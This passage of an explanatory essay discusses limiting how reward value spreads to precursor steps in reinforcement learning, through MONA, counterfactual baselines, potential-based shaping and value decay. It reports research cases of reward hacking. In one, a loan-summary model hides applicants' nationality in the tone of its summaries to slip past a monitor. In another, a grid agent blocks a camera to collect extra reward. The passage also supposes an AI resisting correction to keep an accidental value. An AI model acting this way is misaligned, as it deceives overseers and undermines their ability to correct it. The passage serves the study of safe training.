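The second environment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model averaged about 0.4. The other model scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same facts in a warmer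 or colder tone depending on nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, that model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the results looked much the same. The MONA model's fairness in this task therefore came mostly from the lack of a link between the decision and the summary, with little contribution from good approval.

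The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to the worked examples of value spreading back. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn only one reward. But it can first block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If it pushes in one box in 6 steps, it earns 0.94. If it blocks the camera and pushes in both in 15 steps, it earns 1.85. Blocking the camera brings no reward itself, so an ordinary learner comes to value it only because it leads to more reward later.

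The researchers used the values from an ideal policy that pushes in a single box as approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures for a neural-network agent from the data those researchers released.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA could also remove an existing habit. The researchers started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced that policy with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn it. They plotted the best of three runs but report that the other two were similar.

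### How far to let the agent look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues also tested longer horizons, letting the Camera Dropbox agent optimise over several steps before approval took over. This kind of horizon gives full or nearly full weight to rewards inside it and none to those beyond, whereas a discount factor reduces distant rewards smoothly. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons. That range widened when the hack was made harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera. A designer would seldom know how many steps an undiscovered hack needs, so they would have to err towards a short horizon.

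A shorter horizon is not always safer or less effective. The researchers built a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step is misleading. An agent can also complete the first part of a hack for some other reason and then need only a short horizon to finish it. The researchers argue that this is much less likely than finding a hack by optimising for it.

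MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, a step could be 4,096 tokens long, so the model could, for example, write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

That advice would be hard to follow in a brain-like AI, where each thought is a state and a new one may come every second or faster. No person could approve them all, so the designers would need a trained model to do it. Heath tried a simple form of this in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

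This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained the agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most settings only once. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. More training might have restored the intended behaviour, the hacking or both.

Of the four aims, MONA does well at limiting the number of precursors that gain value. A step no longer gains value merely because it leads to reward, and the overseer decides which steps are worth encouraging. MONA does less to help old values fade. Approval is a reward, so an approved step is rewarding in its own right, even if the overseer thinks of it only as a means. If the goal changes, the agent will keep taking the step until the overseer changes the approval and retrains the agent.

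MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, because experts took it for a mistake and only later thought it brilliant. In theory, a MONA agent whose approval comes from an expert's own values does at least as well as the expert, so the method is not limited to imitation. But in January 2025 the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of the time, which they considered weak enough for developers to find and correct most hacks.

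### Crediting what made a difference

TD learning gives value to whatever reliably comes before a reward, whether or not it helps produce the reward. Suppose the AI always straightens the window on its screen before it opens a report. With γ at 0.9, straightening the window gets a value of 0.73, even though the report would have opened without it. Perhaps a learner that gave credit only to steps that helped produce the reward would assign value to fewer earlier steps.

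One way to limit the spread of value is to use a *counterfactual baseline*. The learner compares what followed an action with what would have followed a different one, and credits the action only with the difference. Opening the report immediately is worth 0.81, but straightening the window first delays the report and lowers the value to 0.73. Straightening therefore gets credit of 0.73 − 0.81 = −0.08, and the learner no longer treats it as worth doing. This method requires an estimate of what the alternatives would have led to. If the learner has never opened a report without straightening the window, it has to get that estimate from a model.

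*Return decomposition* moves the reward itself. The designer trains a model to predict the total reward from everything that has happened so far, then rewards the learner at each step by the change in that prediction. Suppose the AI recalls the instructions half the time. Recalling them always leads to the intended thought and a reward of 1, and forgetting them leads to no reward. The new rewards are 0.5 for opening the report, another 0.5 for recalling the instructions or −0.5 for forgetting them, and 0 for the intended thought. Without discounting, these are the TD errors of a learner whose predictions are already accurate, as in the example where cue A led to cue B on half of all trials.

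After each reward, the expected future reward is zero, so the values of all the states after the report opens fall to zero. This would fully satisfy a designer who only wanted small values, but the reward now comes from recalling the instructions rather than from the intended thought. The method speeds up learning by rewarding a decisive step immediately, which is the opposite of what a designer wants if the AI is supposed to care about the intended thought.

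Both methods also leave the most worrying precursors in place. In an earlier example, a report from one client had a value of 0.36 and a report from another had a value of 0.04, because the first client's reports led to the intended thought more often. If the AI can choose between them, favouring the first client increases its reward, as do money, computing time and a blocked camera. A counterfactual baseline would credit the choice of client with the full difference of 0.32.

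An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They returned to the loan task and changed how approval was calculated. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy of a language model read it and made the decision, and the resulting reward became the summary's approval. This measured how much the summary helped, without letting the model in training coordinate with its own later step. The reward hacking came back. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the tone without being trained to. Biased summaries received higher approval because they increased the reward, which the approval measured accurately.

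To find out what kind of hack ordinary reinforcement learning had produced, the researchers also compared the reward when the trained model made its own decision with the reward when a frozen copy decided from the same summary. Early in training the gap was small, so the model was exploiting reactions that any copy of it would have had. Later the gap widened, as the model learned to write summaries that it could read better than the frozen copy could. For the MONA model, the gap was about half its reward, because it wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them.

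They therefore advise against basing approval on what actually happens. At one end of their list of ways to construct approval, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally, which they consider among the safest options. At the other end, the overseer replays the whole episode and copies the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be without seeing its result, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

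### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often pay an agent for useful steps to help it learn, a practice known as *reward shaping*. This puts reward directly on precursors, so it might seem certain to distort the agent's aims. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of it does not. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

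F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Conversely, if the extra reward does not have this form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

The proof uses the same cancellation as the sum of errors over a trial. Along any path, the agent gains γΦ when it enters a state and loses Φ one step later when it leaves. The loss is discounted by one more factor of γ, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero when an episode ends, only the potential of the starting state is left. The value of every action in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the order of the actions stays the same.

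Suppose recalling the instructions has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9. The AI receives 0.45 when it moves from opening the report to recalling the instructions, and loses 0.5 when it moves on. Discounted to the start, these sum to 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. If the designer gives the 0.45 but forgets to subtract the 0.5, the AI can keep going back to opening the report and recalling the instructions again, and collect 0.45 each time.

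| Extra reward | Value of finishing the report | Value of going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0 |
| Potential-based | 0.81 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.45 with no charge | 1.26 | 2.37 |

With the plain bonus, the AI does best by never reaching the intended thought.

Potential-based shaping achieves the fourth aim for the reward it adds, because once learning is complete that reward does not affect which action the AI chooses. It can also make stored values as small as the designer likes. In the example, the value of recalling the instructions falls from 0.90 to 0.40. If the designer set each state's potential equal to its original value, every stored value would become zero, but the AI would behave the same way. Its choices would depend on the shaped rewards, which would be zero for the best action and negative for the others. The size of a stored value is therefore a poor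 measure of how much an AI will do for a precursor.

The theorem also applies to unwanted policies, so if blocking a camera is the best policy under the original reward, it remains the best under any potential-based shaping. The guarantee covers only the policy the agent reaches after looking all the way ahead, not what it does while still learning.

The guarantee that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged does not hold for an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering the next state but ignores the Φ(s′) that will be subtracted when it leaves. Since Φ(s) is the same whichever action it chooses, the extra reward affects its choice only through Φ(s′), which is its only source of foresight. This is MONA with γΦ(s′) as the approval.

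### Fixing values and letting others decay

Designers could also set values directly. In Byrnes's plan, they would set the value of human flourishing very high and might then protect it from further learning. Precursors would still gain value. If the value of the intended thought stays at 1, the value of recalling the instructions still rises to 0.90. But protecting the intended concept's value would prevent lags like the one in which a falling reward leaves that concept with a lower value than its precursor for thirty episodes.

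Byrnes suggests letting the other values from before the edit fade gradually while the AI learns new ones for steps that serve flourishing. A designer could go further and make the decay permanent, so that every stored value except the intended concept's shrank by a fixed percentage after each episode. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the value of recalling the instructions would settle as follows.

| Decay per episode | Value if the AI uses the step every episode | Episodes for half the value to go once the AI stops using it |
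|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | never |
| 1% | 0.82 | 69 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 7 |

Of the methods so far, only decay removes a value without the AI repeating the step and getting less than it predicted. It would have erased the value that a slamming door once gained by coincidence. Decay also makes values smaller, especially for distant precursors, because each link in the chain loses some. With 5% decay, opening the report would be worth about 0.35 instead of 0.81.

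Decay also erases the value of steps that are useful but rarely needed. Suppose the AI needs to restore a backup once every hundred episodes, and doing so is worth 0.90 each time. Even with a decay of 1% per episode, about 63% of the stored value is lost between uses. The value just before each use settles at about 0.05, so the AI would have almost no stored inclination to restore a backup when it needed to. A designer could exempt such steps from decay, but would have to know in advance which they were.

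Stopping all updates at the end of training prevents new precursors from gaining value, which limits how many have it. But the value of recalling the instructions stays at 0.90 permanently, even if the instructions become obsolete, because prediction errors can no longer lower it. The AI also can't learn values for the steps of a new task.

Freezing stored values may not preserve what the designers wanted. Each value is attached to a pattern of activity in the AI, and the meaning of that pattern can change as the AI learns about the world. The value stored for "human flourishing" could stay at 1 while the concept came to include things the designers would have rejected. To rule this out, they would also have to stop the AI's world-model from changing, and the AI would lose most of its usefulness.

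### The value drift dilemma

In notes on giving an AI drives like those behind human compassion and pride, Byrnes describes this as part of a more general problem he calls the value drift dilemma. If designers don't lock in some of the AI's present values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't work out what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking those values in rules out moral growth, and the AI may break when the world changes.

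He describes a similar dilemma about training signals. If a system keeps labelling situations as good or bad and the AI keeps learning from the labels, new technology will eventually produce situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If the AI stops learning from the labels, what it learned earlier will gradually lose its original meaning as the AI's concepts change.

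Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, and says he has repeatedly rejected one plan because of the first option and the next because of the second. He notes that people would face these dilemmas even if nobody could build such an AI, since human values drift too. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to leave values open and keep learning, as human societies do. He hopes an AI would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

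A reader of the notes suggested, roughly, that the AI could predict where a change to its own values would eventually lead and reject the change if it led to torture, for example. But it is hard to stop the AI from protecting every accidental value in the same way. An AI that had come to value opening reports might foresee that a correction would end this, and resist the correction. Foresight can therefore protect the intended concept only if the AI can already distinguish that concept from its precursors, and stored numbers alone don't contain that distinction.

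### Stored value and worked-out value

Any limit on the spread of value faces a general objection. An AI whose goal is for people to flourish has to place some value on charging its battery, or it will stop working. It can store that value from past experience or work it out afresh by planning. If the designers restrict what it can store, a capable AI will work out that charging now leads to flourishing later, and will value charging just as much when it chooses what to do. A limit on storage would then either make the AI less competent or make no difference.

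The argument also applies to MONA. Training that looks one step ahead removes the incentive to learn a long plan, but the trained model may still be able to make one. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn by predicting one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks, and cite an essay by Richard Ngo that questions short-sighted training partly for this reason.

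The argument is right about the moment of choice, but the two kinds of value behave differently afterwards. Suppose the AI learns that recalling the instructions no longer leads to the intended thought. A planner that scores its plans only by the intended thought gives the step a value of zero at the next decision. A stored value, with a learning rate (α) of 0.1, takes 22 repetitions without the intended thought to fall below a tenth of its original level, and it doesn't change if the AI never repeats the step.

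Value computed by planning also depends on the circumstances. A planner values charging only when the battery is low, whereas a learner that stores a single value for charging is somewhat inclined to charge even a full battery. A plan includes the purpose of each step, so someone who could read it could check the reason for a step, which a stored number doesn't include.

These advantages depend on how the AI plans. Its model of the environment has to reflect that the link is broken, and it has to search far enough ahead to reach the goal. If it stops early and relies on the stored value of the state it has reached, the old value affects its choice again. Searching further takes more computation. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 100,000 five-step plans. Practical systems store values to avoid this computation, so a designer is unlikely to do without them completely.

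A designer could still choose which steps can acquire stored value. Charging a battery is frequent and fairly harmless, so a stored value for it saves much planning and does little damage if it persists after charging stops being useful. Storing a value for acquiring money or computing time is riskier, because the AI would keep acquiring them after the reason ran out, whereas an AI that had to work out each time why it needed more would stop. Nobody appears to have tested this selective approach in a brain-like AI, and designers would have to recognise the risky steps in an unlabelled world-model.

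Even then, the division would protect only against values that persist after they stop being useful. If more money would help the AI achieve its goal, planning will give money a high value every time, however values are stored.
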